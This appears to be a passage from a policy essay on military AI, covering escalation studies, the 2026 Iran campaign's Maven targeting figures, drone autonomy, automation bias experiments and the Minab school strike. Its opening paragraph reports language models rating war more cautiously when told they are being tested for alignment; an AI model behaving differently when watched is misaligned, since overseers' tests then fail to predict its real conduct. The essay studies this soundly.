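Models may also behave better when they know they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. Telling them they were being tested for alignment with human values cut the average from 21 to 7, and every model's score fell. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone, but safe-looking test results may not predict what a model will recommend at a military headquarters.

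Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, think such studies have caused too much alarm. They ran a version of Rivera's game with one small model, ten times per setting. Almost eliminating the randomness in the model's answers cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Telling the model to write down ways to de-escalate before acting cut the score by 57 percent.

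This is good news for a careful user, if larger models respond the same way. A rival government would be less reassured, because it cannot see what instructions the other side's officers have typed and might suspect they typed the opposite. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can yet verify that an advanced model will not cause catastrophic escalation in military use. It concludes that two countries relying on their own models could not realistically enforce an arms control agreement.

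### Hidden software and safer defenders

The most serious objection to mutual restraint is that it is difficult to verify, for weapons as well as for language models. Governments can control the ores and centrifuges that nuclear programmes need, but Altmann and Sauer point out that the parts for autonomous weapons increasingly come from civilian industry. The price of one type of sensor for self-driving cars had dropped from five figures to a few hundred dollars by 2017. An inspector could count a country's drones without learning whether they wait for a person's approval, since the owner of a drone like the Altius can change that with new instructions. A government could also show inspectors one version of the software and load another when war begins. In the two-state game, hidden cheating of this kind makes restraint unattractive.

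Advocates of speed add that automation can make a defender less likely to act rashly. Horowitz argues that governments confident in their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI, while those that doubt it may automate more. Software that made retaliatory forces harder to destroy, or gave more reliable warning of an attack, could therefore make a hasty launch less likely.

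By most accounts, the Soviet Union's Perimeter system would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the general staff. With this system in place, leaders who feared that a first strike would kill them before they could respond may have felt less need to launch on a doubtful warning. But it also meant that a fault in a machine could help start a nuclear war.

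Defences can frighten rivals as well. The superpowers limited their anti-missile systems during the Cold War partly because a country with good defences might risk striking first and hope to stop the weakened retaliation. A sensible agreement would have to distinguish between automation that protects a country's ability to retaliate and automation that threatens someone else's, though some automation, such as software that finds submarines, could do both.

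Horowitz thinks the effect of AI may also change over time. People tend to overestimate a new technology and stop looking for errors, and later they may trust it less than it deserves. A warning system could therefore be dangerous in its first years and useful afterwards. But he accepts that researchers do not yet have the evidence to measure AI's effect on strategic stability, so both sides of this dispute rely mainly on theory and Cold War history.

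### China's position and practice

At the UN weapons talks in 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined them very narrowly, as weapons that, among other things, killed indiscriminately and that nobody could stop once they had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China would give up little under the ban.

According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Chinese military writers describe a move towards "intelligentized" warfare, in which better decisions and faster kill chains determine who wins. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the army displayed ground robots that included "robotic wolves". The parade did not show how well the robots work or who controls them, but China's preparations suggest much more strongly than its diplomacy does that it is taking part in the race.

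Some Chinese academics describe the danger much as American advocates of restraint do. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) warns that when one country speeds up its military use of AI, others are likely to adjust in response. It adds that rivals know little about each other's systems and lack mature channels for handling incidents involving them. It cites President Trump's June memorandum, which allows a classified annex to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, so outsiders may not learn how the rules on human oversight change. Foreign governments could make the same complaint about the secrecy of China's armed forces.

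### Nuclear pledges, summits and safe distances

The United States and China agreed on one limit in November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made some commitment of this kind, all except Israel and North Korea.

The two-state game suggests why this was possible. The loss from an accidental nuclear war is so large that even a leader who took only a small share of it into account would keep human review, whatever the rival did. Governments that make the pledge are therefore promising to do what they already have good reason to do, so it is weak evidence that they would accept limits on drones, where an accident would do less harm and speed may bring a larger advantage. The pledge also leaves them free to use AI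 in the warning systems and analysis that inform a president's decision.

Broader declarations have been voluntary. Sixty countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. A separate series of summits, REAIM, began in The Hague the same year, and the United States and China joined its call for responsible use. In Seoul in 2024, about sixty countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed plan. The third summit was held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

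Horowitz proposes a more modest Autonomous Incidents Agreement. Its model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. The new agreement would give armed forces a place to share information about the autonomous systems they deploy.

Rivals could also agree on rules about behaviour that each can observe without inspecting any software. For example, both sides could keep their drones at least 10 km apart, a distance either could check by radar. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 200 seconds to cover that distance, so officers would have more than three minutes to ask what had happened before a stray one arrived. The rule would help much less with missiles, which can cross the same gap in 10 to 33 seconds, and it would not stop a government that had already decided to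 attack.

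## Does faster targeting win wars?

All four positions depend partly on how much advantage a force gains by automating. A government might reasonably accept more mistakes if faster targeting wins wars, but it has less reason to give up checks if speed mostly lets a force hit more targets. The American campaign against Iran in 2026 is the largest test so far, because US forces had never used Maven in combat on that scale.

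### Targets struck

The campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February. Defense One, citing military fact sheets, reported that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 6 April, the 38th day, the total was above 13,000, according to the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. That averages about 340 a day, but the pace varied. The table combines earlier CENTCOM totals with a figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief.

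| Days of the campaign | Total struck by the end of the period | Average per day in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2–4 | 2,000 | 330 |
| 5–13 | 6,000 | 440 |
| 14–29 | 11,000 | 310 |
| 30–38 | 13,000 | 220 |

These averages are rough because the totals are rounded, but they broadly agree with a CSIS count, cited by Al-Monitor (2026), in which the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

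The first day was unusual because the forces did not have to find most of those targets that day. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the attack followed "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" against those targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. The figure of 1,000 is therefore much better evidence of how many weapons the United States could deliver against a prepared list than of how quickly software can produce a new one.

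Comparisons with earlier wars are also uncertain. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If it was only slightly more than double, American forces were already striking several hundred targets a day with the old methods. Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of Project Maven, said in an interview that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI" (Hendrix, 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*). CENTCOM has said that AI cut some steps from days or hours to seconds, but the Pentagon and Palantir, which builds Maven's platform, declined to tell Al-Monitor how well Maven had performed.

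### Targets processed

The most impressive figures come from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced Maven's computer-vision models. Steckler reports the official's account that staff once processed fewer than 100 targets a day, that computer vision raised this to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised it to 5,000. CSIS traces the tenfold and fivefold increases to an anonymous official in Manson's book, so they are one insider's estimate, not a published measurement.

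Processing a target means taking it through some part of the work before a strike, but the official's account does not specify which part. It also omits how many targets were correct and how many targets staff rejected. Maven's last public accuracy score dates from 2024.

A campaign can go no faster than its slowest stage. If a force has the aircraft and munitions to strike 340 targets a day, raising its processing capacity from 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 adds no strikes. The 340 was not a hard ceiling. Hegseth said US forces carried out more than 800 strikes in the hours before the April ceasefire, according to Army Times (2026), though that is still far below 5,000.

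Spare processing capacity is still useful because commanders can choose the 340 most important targets from a longer list, and fewer people can prepare it. Neither advantage requires a force to approve strikes faster. If a force can already process more targets than it can hit, it can use the spare capacity to check them.

### How Maven saved time

Maven began as a modest effort to help analysts get through more drone video than they could watch. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, describes the demonstration that persuaded the Pentagon to start the project in April 2017. A start-up had charged $120,000 to train a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared.

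The first users, special operations forces in Somalia, soon disconnected the software. It processed each still frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and it labelled everything. Developers sent someone to work beside the analysts and adjust it. During a live raid, it then detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed, although more than half of its detections at the time were still wrong.

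After Google left the project, Palantir built the platform that became the Maven Smart System. Its main innovation was putting everything on one map. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 sources of data in 2024, and Stanley said staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Some of the time Maven saves therefore comes from ordinary data integration, which would be useful even if a person still examined every target as carefully as before.

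The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing Maven for targeting in 2020. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to send Ukrainian forces "points of interest", a deliberately vague name for the approximate locations of possible targets. The corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. Ukrainian forces decided for themselves what to strike.

The same corps ran the exercises in which about 20 people matched a 2003 targeting staff of more than 2,000. The original source for that result is *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which draws on interviews and a visit to a development exercise. The exercises progressed from simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco left out operational details because the system was in use, so readers cannot see how the corps measured performance. The exercises are good evidence that Maven saves labour,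 but they don't show whether the smaller cell would win a war sooner, because practice targets do not adapt.

Probasco also reports the Army's goal of 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour. These include decisions to dismiss a target, so a unit could meet the goal while firing at very few targets.

Sullivan says that Israel identified 100 targets a day in its war in Gaza instead of 50 a year, but the figure comes from Aviv Kochavi, the army's former chief of staff, who was describing the earlier fighting of 2021. Kochavi said in a 2023 interview that the army attacked about half of those targets. Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by +972 Magazine, which reported that a system called Lavender flagged some 37,000 people as suspected militants. That figure doesn't count strikes, and the Israeli military disputes parts of the investigation. Even with this many targets, the war in Gaza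 lasted two years before the ceasefire of October 2025.

### What the strikes achieved

A third kind of figure measures the damage the strikes did to the enemy. Trump told the armed forces to destroy Iran's missiles and drones, its navy, and the industry that could replace them. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) announced that the armed forces had met all three objectives. It listed 150 warships, 97 percent of Iran's naval mines, and most of its ballistic missiles and launchers as destroyed.

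Caine told reporters that American forces and their partners had attacked about 90 percent of Iran's weapons factories, according to Breaking Defense's *As 2-week ceasefire takes hold, Pentagon touts ‘decisive military victory’* (2026). That figure includes every factory attacked, whether it will be out of use for a week or ten years.

The evidence on missiles is contradictory. On 19 March Hegseth said that Iran's ballistic missile attacks on US forces had fallen by 90 percent, according to KQ2, an American television station. About two weeks later, US intelligence found that roughly half of Iran's launchers were intact, according to Ynet's *US intelligence*. Israeli officials estimated that 25 percent were still operational, but excluded launchers buried in tunnels.

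By early May Iran had about 75 percent of its pre-war mobile launchers and 70 percent of its pre-war missiles, a US official said in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Trump put the missile figure at 18 or 19 percent. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that intelligence agencies had found Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. The agencies also found that about 90 percent of its underground missile facilities were at least partly usable, according to Kyiv Post's *US Intel Says Iran Retains Most Missile Sites*. The administration called such reporting "disgraceful" in a statement quoted in Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*.

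Hegseth's figure and the intelligence estimates can both be right, though Trump's figure is much harder to reconcile with them. If a bomb blocks the entrance to a tunnel, the launcher inside cannot fire until crews clear it, and the number of attacks falls. Strikes can therefore suppress a missile force for weeks without destroying it. Finding such a tunnel faster would not have helped much, because the difficult part is destroying what is inside.

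The political results have been poor. Two diplomatic efforts had paused the fighting by August, but neither had produced a lasting agreement, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that the United States was still widening a naval blockade in November. In early December, according to CBS News, Iran said mines were hitting more tankers in the Strait of Hormuz despite American protection, and it was holding to its demands for ending the war. If the White House was right that 97 percent of the mines were gone in April, the remaining 3 percent or mines Iran has acquired since are enough to threaten shipping.

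Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American air strikes in Iran but did not bring strategic success. He compares the strike totals to the hundreds of thousands of US attack sorties over Vietnam, a count that also measured effort and gave little indication of who was winning. Events since August have supported his judgement. However, he does not compare the campaign with a slower one against the same enemy, so we cannot conclude from the war that speed was useless.

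Advocates of speed can reasonably reply that targeting software is meant to help a force hit military targets, and that politicians are responsible for choosing goals that bombing can achieve. A 90 percent fall in missile attacks meant fewer missiles aimed at American troops, and a slower campaign would have given Iran more time to fire. They can add that Iran was the much weaker side, and that speed would matter more against China.

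The point about missile attacks is persuasive, although nobody outside the Pentagon knows how much of the fall in attacks was due to Maven and how much to the number of bombers. The point about politicians is also fair, but it implies that speed does not win wars by itself, and the Pentagon's January strategy promised that it would. The argument about China is a reasonable guess, but China would presumably automate too, and each side's speed would then partly cancel the other's.

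### Eight barriers

Steckler's study, which the Carnegie Endowment published in August 2026, is mainly about why armed forces are slow to adopt AI at all. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at the research centre GovAI, used autonomous drones as a case study and interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian forces, industry and universities. He sorted the obstacles into eight groups and judged what would happen to each if the United States went to war with a country of similar strength.

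| Barrier | Example | Would a major war remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object-detection models small enough for a drone do about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | Partly |
| Culture | The Army kept a programme pairing helicopters with Shadow drones until 2025, though units were leaving the drones at home | Yes, after early resistance |
| Bureaucracy | The Replicator programme promised thousands of drones by August 2025 and delivered hundreds | Largely |
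| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an ageing surveillance drone | Largely |
| Industry | One manufacturer says drones cost 100 times more to build without Chinese parts | No |
| Testing | Tests take 21 percent of the development cost of fixed-wing aircraft | Partly |
| Integration | Units need new doctrine, training, airspace rules and supplies | No |
| Human oversight | Pilots waited up to an hour for permission to fire in Afghanistan in the late 2010s | Partly |

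The method is qualitative. It identifies obstacles and gives examples, but it does not measure how many months of delay each one causes, and another researcher might have judged some of them differently. Its most useful result is that Congress can approve money within days in a crisis but cannot create a domestic supply of batteries, motors and rare earth minerals that quickly.

Steckler therefore warns that adaptation may come too late once a major war has started. The United States agreed to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine in May 2023, but the first arrived in August 2024, and Ukrainian pilots needed several more months to fly them consistently. Haste can also cause losses. The United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production during the Second World War before finishing its tests, and lost more of the aircraft to engine trouble than to enemy fire.

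Advocates of speed can cite this warning as a reason to move now. They can also point to LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that an American company copied from Iran's Shahed. The company, which may have as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later.

But the warning is mostly about factories, training and doctrine. Removing human approval of strikes would ease only one of the eight barriers, and Steckler wants to keep people in charge of decisions such as weighing harm to civilians. He also recommends expanding the Pentagon's testing staff. A government that took his advice would buy drones and train with them sooner, while keeping most of the checks on their use.

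### What drones still need pilots for

Ukraine sends out roughly 9,000 drones a day. Most are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Steckler reports that, as of August 2026, every uncrewed system in use there still needed at least one pilot, and many needed a crew. Soldiers told him that a new pilot takes about three months to become even minimally effective. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025, and it probably would not have done so if software could replace them.

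Drone software can recognise some kinds of target and navigate without satellite signals. It can also provide terminal guidance, which steers the drone into a target the pilot has already selected, even after jamming has cut the pilot's link. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells guidance modules for $300 per drone.

The benefit seems large. Steckler cites a March 2025 CSIS report that found AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Suppose a drone costs $700 without a navigation module and $1,000 with one, and the module raises the arrival rate from 15 to 75 percent. The cost per arrival then falls from about $4,700 to about $1,300, and the pilot makes fewer than two flights per arrival instead of nearly seven. But drones that arrive do not always hit their target, and the report found that precision remained low.

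A fibre-optic cable solves the same problem, and it also keeps working when the drone drops so low that hills or the curve of the earth would block a radio signal. The pilot can see the target until impact and change course if it turns out to be a decoy. A Ukrainian fibre-optic drone, built with a British partner, won the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. The choice between cable and software is largely an engineering one, and on a short flight the cable can beat jamming while leaving every decision with a person.

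Autonomy would have a clearer advantage if one pilot could control many drones, or if drones could search for targets beyond the reach of a cable. Swarms do not yet provide that advantage. They still work under at least one pilot, and the chief executive of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated" in January 2026. Choosing a target is harder than flying to one, because the software has to tell a working tank from a burnt-out one, and soldiers from civilians, while both armies put out inflatable and plywood decoys. The larger models that might make these distinctions take too long to run on a small drone.

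### Where the gain is clear

The best evidence for speed comes from defence against missiles and drones. The White House reported that US forces intercepted more than 700 ballistic missiles and 1,000 attack drones during the 38 days, but it did not say how many got through, so the figures do not give a success rate. The timing of ship defence is better evidence, because taking 20 seconds to approve a shot can leave a crew no time for a second. Even in defence, automation has led to deaths. In 2003 American Patriot batteries, working in a largely automatic mode, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew.

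Terminal guidance under jamming is the other clear case, because the software lets a strike succeed when jamming would otherwise make it fail, and a person still chooses the target.

Faster targeting ought to help against targets that move, such as a rocket launcher that will drive away in ten minutes. The fall in Iranian missile attacks suggests that it may have helped, but the public evidence does not separate its effect from those of other factors. AI also helps with planning and paperwork, mostly by saving staff time, and a force can get that benefit without giving up human approval of strikes.

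Neither Iran nor Gaza provides good evidence that processing more buildings and other fixed targets faster wins a war. Planners had worked on the Iran target list for months, so another week of checking would have added little delay. The Iranian school that US forces hit was among the first day's targets, and its building had once been part of a military complex.

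## Can people still check decisions at machine speed?

Keeping a person in the loop protects civilians only if that person sometimes stops a bad strike. Supporters of human control, and many supporters of testing, expect the approver to have enough time to do so. Keith Dear, a managing director at the technology company Fujitsu, thinks the arrangement cannot last. On a panel reported in Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control*, he said that keeping someone in the loop as warfare accelerates is "a choice to lose". Elke Schwarz, a political theorist on the same panel, urged extreme caution and said that people are more likely to trust a machine's decision when they have less time to overrule it. Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that AI systems in the Iran war had largely worked as programmed, and that the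 people behind them may be unable to keep up.

### Minutes per target

The average time available to review a target is the reviewers' total working hours divided by the number of targets. The table assumes 20 reviewers on duty at all hours, an illustrative number taken from the US Army cell that matched a staff of 2,000 in exercises. The last column shows the time available to a single person who must see every target, such as a lawyer or the officer authorized to approve strikes.

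| Targets to review | Time each, 20 reviewers | Time each, one approver |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 29 minutes | 86 seconds |
| 5,000 a day | 5 minutes 46 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 1,000 an hour | 72 seconds | 3.6 seconds |

The three rows match the first day's strikes in Iran, Maven's reported processing capacity and the Army's goal for decisions. Keeping 20 people on duty around the clock takes a staff of 60 on eight-hour shifts. If the whole staff is 20, every figure in the middle column falls by two thirds.

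Five minutes may be plenty of time to review a tank in open desert, because the image shows most of what a reviewer needs. It is very little for a building, because the roof looks the same whether the rooms below hold rockets or pupils. A force only has to review the targets it can strike, and time becomes scarce mainly when it tries to get through everything on the software's list. At the Iran campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, 20 reviewers on duty around the clock could have spent about 85 minutes on each one.

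The number of mistaken targets that pass review equals the number of targets times the share that are wrong times the share of those that reviewers miss. In a hypothetical case, if 10 percent of 1,000 targets are wrong and reviewers miss half of the errors, 50 mistaken targets get through. With 5,000 targets and the same rates, 250 get through. If shorter reviews also cause reviewers to miss 80 percent of the errors, 400 get through, so a fivefold increase in targets leads to eight times as many missed errors.

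### Two aircraft disasters with opposite causes

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the cruiser Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even with evidence that the machine is more reliable. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgement and shot it down. In Kreps's milder account, the crew misread ambiguous signals. Both accounts place the error with the crew rather than the system, which counts against the assumption that human approval can only make a weapon safer.

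The Patriot crews who shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003 made the opposite mistake. Kane and Chaudhry write that the batteries' largely automatic mode had conditioned operators to always trust the system's output. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that when the system's assumptions stopped holding, the operators had no way to question its sensor data. The Patriot had one narrow job and decades of testing behind it. Even a well-tested system can therefore meet conditions its testers did not foresee, and operators who can only agree with it cannot correct the errors that result.

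The two cases show why training is difficult. A course that taught crews to doubt the machine might have saved the aircraft over Iraq, but it could have made the Vincennes crew even more willing to ignore Aegis. Both crews needed a way to tell whether the system was right on that occasion.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The most disputed case is Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly flagged 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to Kane and Chaudhry, +972 Magazine reported that officers put its error rate at 10 percent and that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. If the 37,000 and 10 percent figures are right, Lavender wrongly flagged about 3,700 people. Five people could review the entire list in roughly a working week at 20 seconds a name, but would need almost two years at half an hour a name.

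The Israeli military disputes aspects of the investigation. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post report, also think the claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders chose to accept under their rules of engagement.

The two accounts imply different reforms. If reviewers really had only 20 seconds, more time might have helped them catch mistakes. But if commanders had already decided that a certain error rate was acceptable, a reviewer with half an hour would have applied the same standard and approved many of the same people. That would be a failure of policy, which training against automation bias would not correct. Outsiders cannot tell how much the time pressure and the policy each contributed.

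### Experiments on deference

Horowitz and Kahn tested these tendencies in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and saw only part of the aircraft. In most rounds a teammate then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether its recommendation was right.

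People who knew the least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20 percent of the time. The figure peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Moderate knowledge seems to make people more willing to follow the AI's advice. But the advice was often right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment at West Point, the US Army's academy, where 236 of the 529 cadets they invited took part. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were no older than 25 and had been to university. They counted mistakes only in the five easier rounds, in which a careful look could settle the answer. Across all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 percent of the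 time and the civilians 9.0 percent. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

This is good news for armed forces, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain it, though they say they cannot prove this. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice against 52 percent for the civilians, who did little better than chance and so had good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

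The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was labelled as extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when it was labelled as still in testing (4.6 percent). Relying on the label is sensible if it is true, which is another reason for honest testing. In the experiment, the label did not indicate which adviser was more accurate, because both were wrong equally often.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that aversion is more common than automation bias. This figure is probably too high, because the comparison seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. It uses 1,592 rounds, which is about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice. Four of the nine versions of each round had advice, so 702 people in five easier rounds should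 have produced about 1,560. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

The design may also make people look more independent than they would be at work. Everyone had to answer before seeing the recommendation, but an analyst using Maven sees a video with the software's yellow boxes already on it. Ten rounds are too few to produce the habit of approval that may develop after several hundred sound recommendations. The experiment also could not test errors of omission, in which people overlook something because the machine raised no alert.

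Good software strengthens people's habit of relying on it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose developers cut the share of wrong targets from 10 percent to 2 percent, and reviewers relax and miss 90 percent of the errors instead of half. Of 1,000 targets, 18 wrong ones now get through instead of 50, but the reviewers catch only two. If the error rate returns to 10 percent before they notice, 90 wrong targets get through, almost twice as many as with the worse software and alert reviewers.

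Maven's accuracy, about 60 percent overall, fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. A reviewer who learned to trust such software in clear weather would need to know when to stop relying on it.

Language models add another difficulty because their fluent explanations make their advice more credible, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out. The paper also cites earlier research, partly from military settings, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to attend to. A targeting cell using a language model during a major attack would have both a heavy workload and fluent advice.

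*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who judged answers with a language model's help were less accurate overall than the model alone. Participants who saw the model's answers without any arguments were more confident in them and usually deferred to the model, which was right 75 percent of the time. When it was wrong, participants who had also seen arguments did better, though this finding comes from an exploratory analysis. Reviewers are there to catch the machine's errors, so a military force that looked only at overall accuracy might wrongly conclude that they should always defer.

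Advocates of speed can fairly cite this result. If a person makes a good system worse on average, requiring that person's approval causes deaths as well as delay. Dear argues that once AI outperforms people at applying the law of war, it becomes unethical not to delegate to it. This argument depends on the machine being better than people, and Maven was not in its last public test.

Teaching soldiers about AI may not be enough either. RealKM (2025) describes two studies, with 240 and 452 participants, in which people used AI to solve logic problems from the American law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance more. This conflicts with the hopeful reading of the West Point result, although the tasks were very different. Logic problems are also a poor substitute for targeting, but the armed forces should check whether their courses make people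 more careful or only more confident.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars (2026) also puts the toll at at least 157. Military investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, but the Pentagon had not published them as of 23 October, so most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from unnamed officials.

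These officials agree that the trouble began with an outdated record. The land had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and American databases still listed it that way. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which found that satellite images had for years shown dividing walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. Some analysts had noticed, but nobody entered the information in the main targeting database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst's note was missed and that systems did not share data.

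Military procedure should have caught this. Officers are supposed to verify old Defense Intelligence Agency data on a target with newer imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. People familiar with American targeting told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that reviewers would also have gone over the list in the last 24 to 48 hours. But a reviewer with outdated information and no older photograph to compare would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

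Albergotti concluded in March that people were to blame and that AI would probably not have made this mistake. Software can compare thousands of old and new images, and even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. This is a serious point in favour of automation. But Albergotti's sources also believed that AI played little part in selecting fixed targets the military had already identified, and later reports contradict this.

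According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said in the autumn that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had once taken hours took minutes. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, which is consistent with Bloomberg's account.

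On current evidence, the software passed on a false record that people had failed to correct for years, and no discrete AI error caused the strike. Nobody has reported that Maven mistook a playground for a parade ground or that its language model invented a target. Kane and Chaudhry reached the same conclusion in August, before Bloomberg's report added an allegation of automation bias. Both explanations can be true, because users can trust a system's output too much even when it handles its data as designed. The allegation may be right, but it rests on anonymous accounts of an unpublished inquiry.

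More time would have helped only if the reviewers had used it to check another source. An officer who spends 29 minutes on a database entry labeled "Revolutionary Guard" will still approve the strike, while one who spends five minutes comparing the entry with a recent photograph may notice the playground. How many of these mistakes reviewers miss depends much more on whether they have a second source than on how much time they have. The pace of the war does not explain the outdated record either, since the military had years to correct it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using such outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Public listings and satellite images make that charge hard to rebut.

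### Ways to strengthen review

Adding reviewers is the simplest remedy. To keep 29 minutes per target at 5,000 targets a day, a force would need 100 reviewers on duty, or 300 people in three shifts. At 1,000 targets an hour, it would need 480 on duty and a staff of 1,440, which would undo most of the reduction from the 2,000 people of 2003. A second reviewer for each target could halve the errors that pass, from 50 to 25 in the earlier example, but only if the two reviewers miss different things. Two people reading the same false record will usually make the same mistake. The experiments described here tested individuals, so they provide no direct evidence of how many errors larger teams would catch.

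A second AI might be cheaper, but it would not necessarily be independent. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) investigates whether language models that audit software rely too heavily on another tool's assurances, as people do. It would be more useful to have a narrower program that compares old and new images of each site and can delay a strike but not approve one. Albergotti's sources said the military already has such software and uses it when a reviewer notices something odd. Running it on every fixed target would have given the reviewers at Minab the comparison they lacked.

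Some evidence supports forcing a delay if people have to think during it. Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* found that asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance. *Is That Clear?* (2026) adds that prompts to deliberate have the same effect, though people like them less. There is no such evidence for a bare waiting period, in which the reviewer just watches a timer. A targeting cell could show analysts the image without the software's label, record their judgement and then reveal the label. This works only for a sample of targets or at a modest tempo, since it gives up much of the time the label was meant to save, and it would not help a ship with a missile 25 seconds away.

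Some ways of showing uncertainty also work. *Is That Clear?* cites studies showing that people rely less on a language model when it expresses doubt in the first person, and that providing sources can help them reject wrong answers. Explanations are riskier, because they can make people accept good and bad advice alike. But according to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. Checking is easy with a link to last week's photograph, but not with a well-written paragraph about why the site is probably military. If the software assigned high confidence to an old record, a confidence score would not have saved the school, but the date of the last verification might have.

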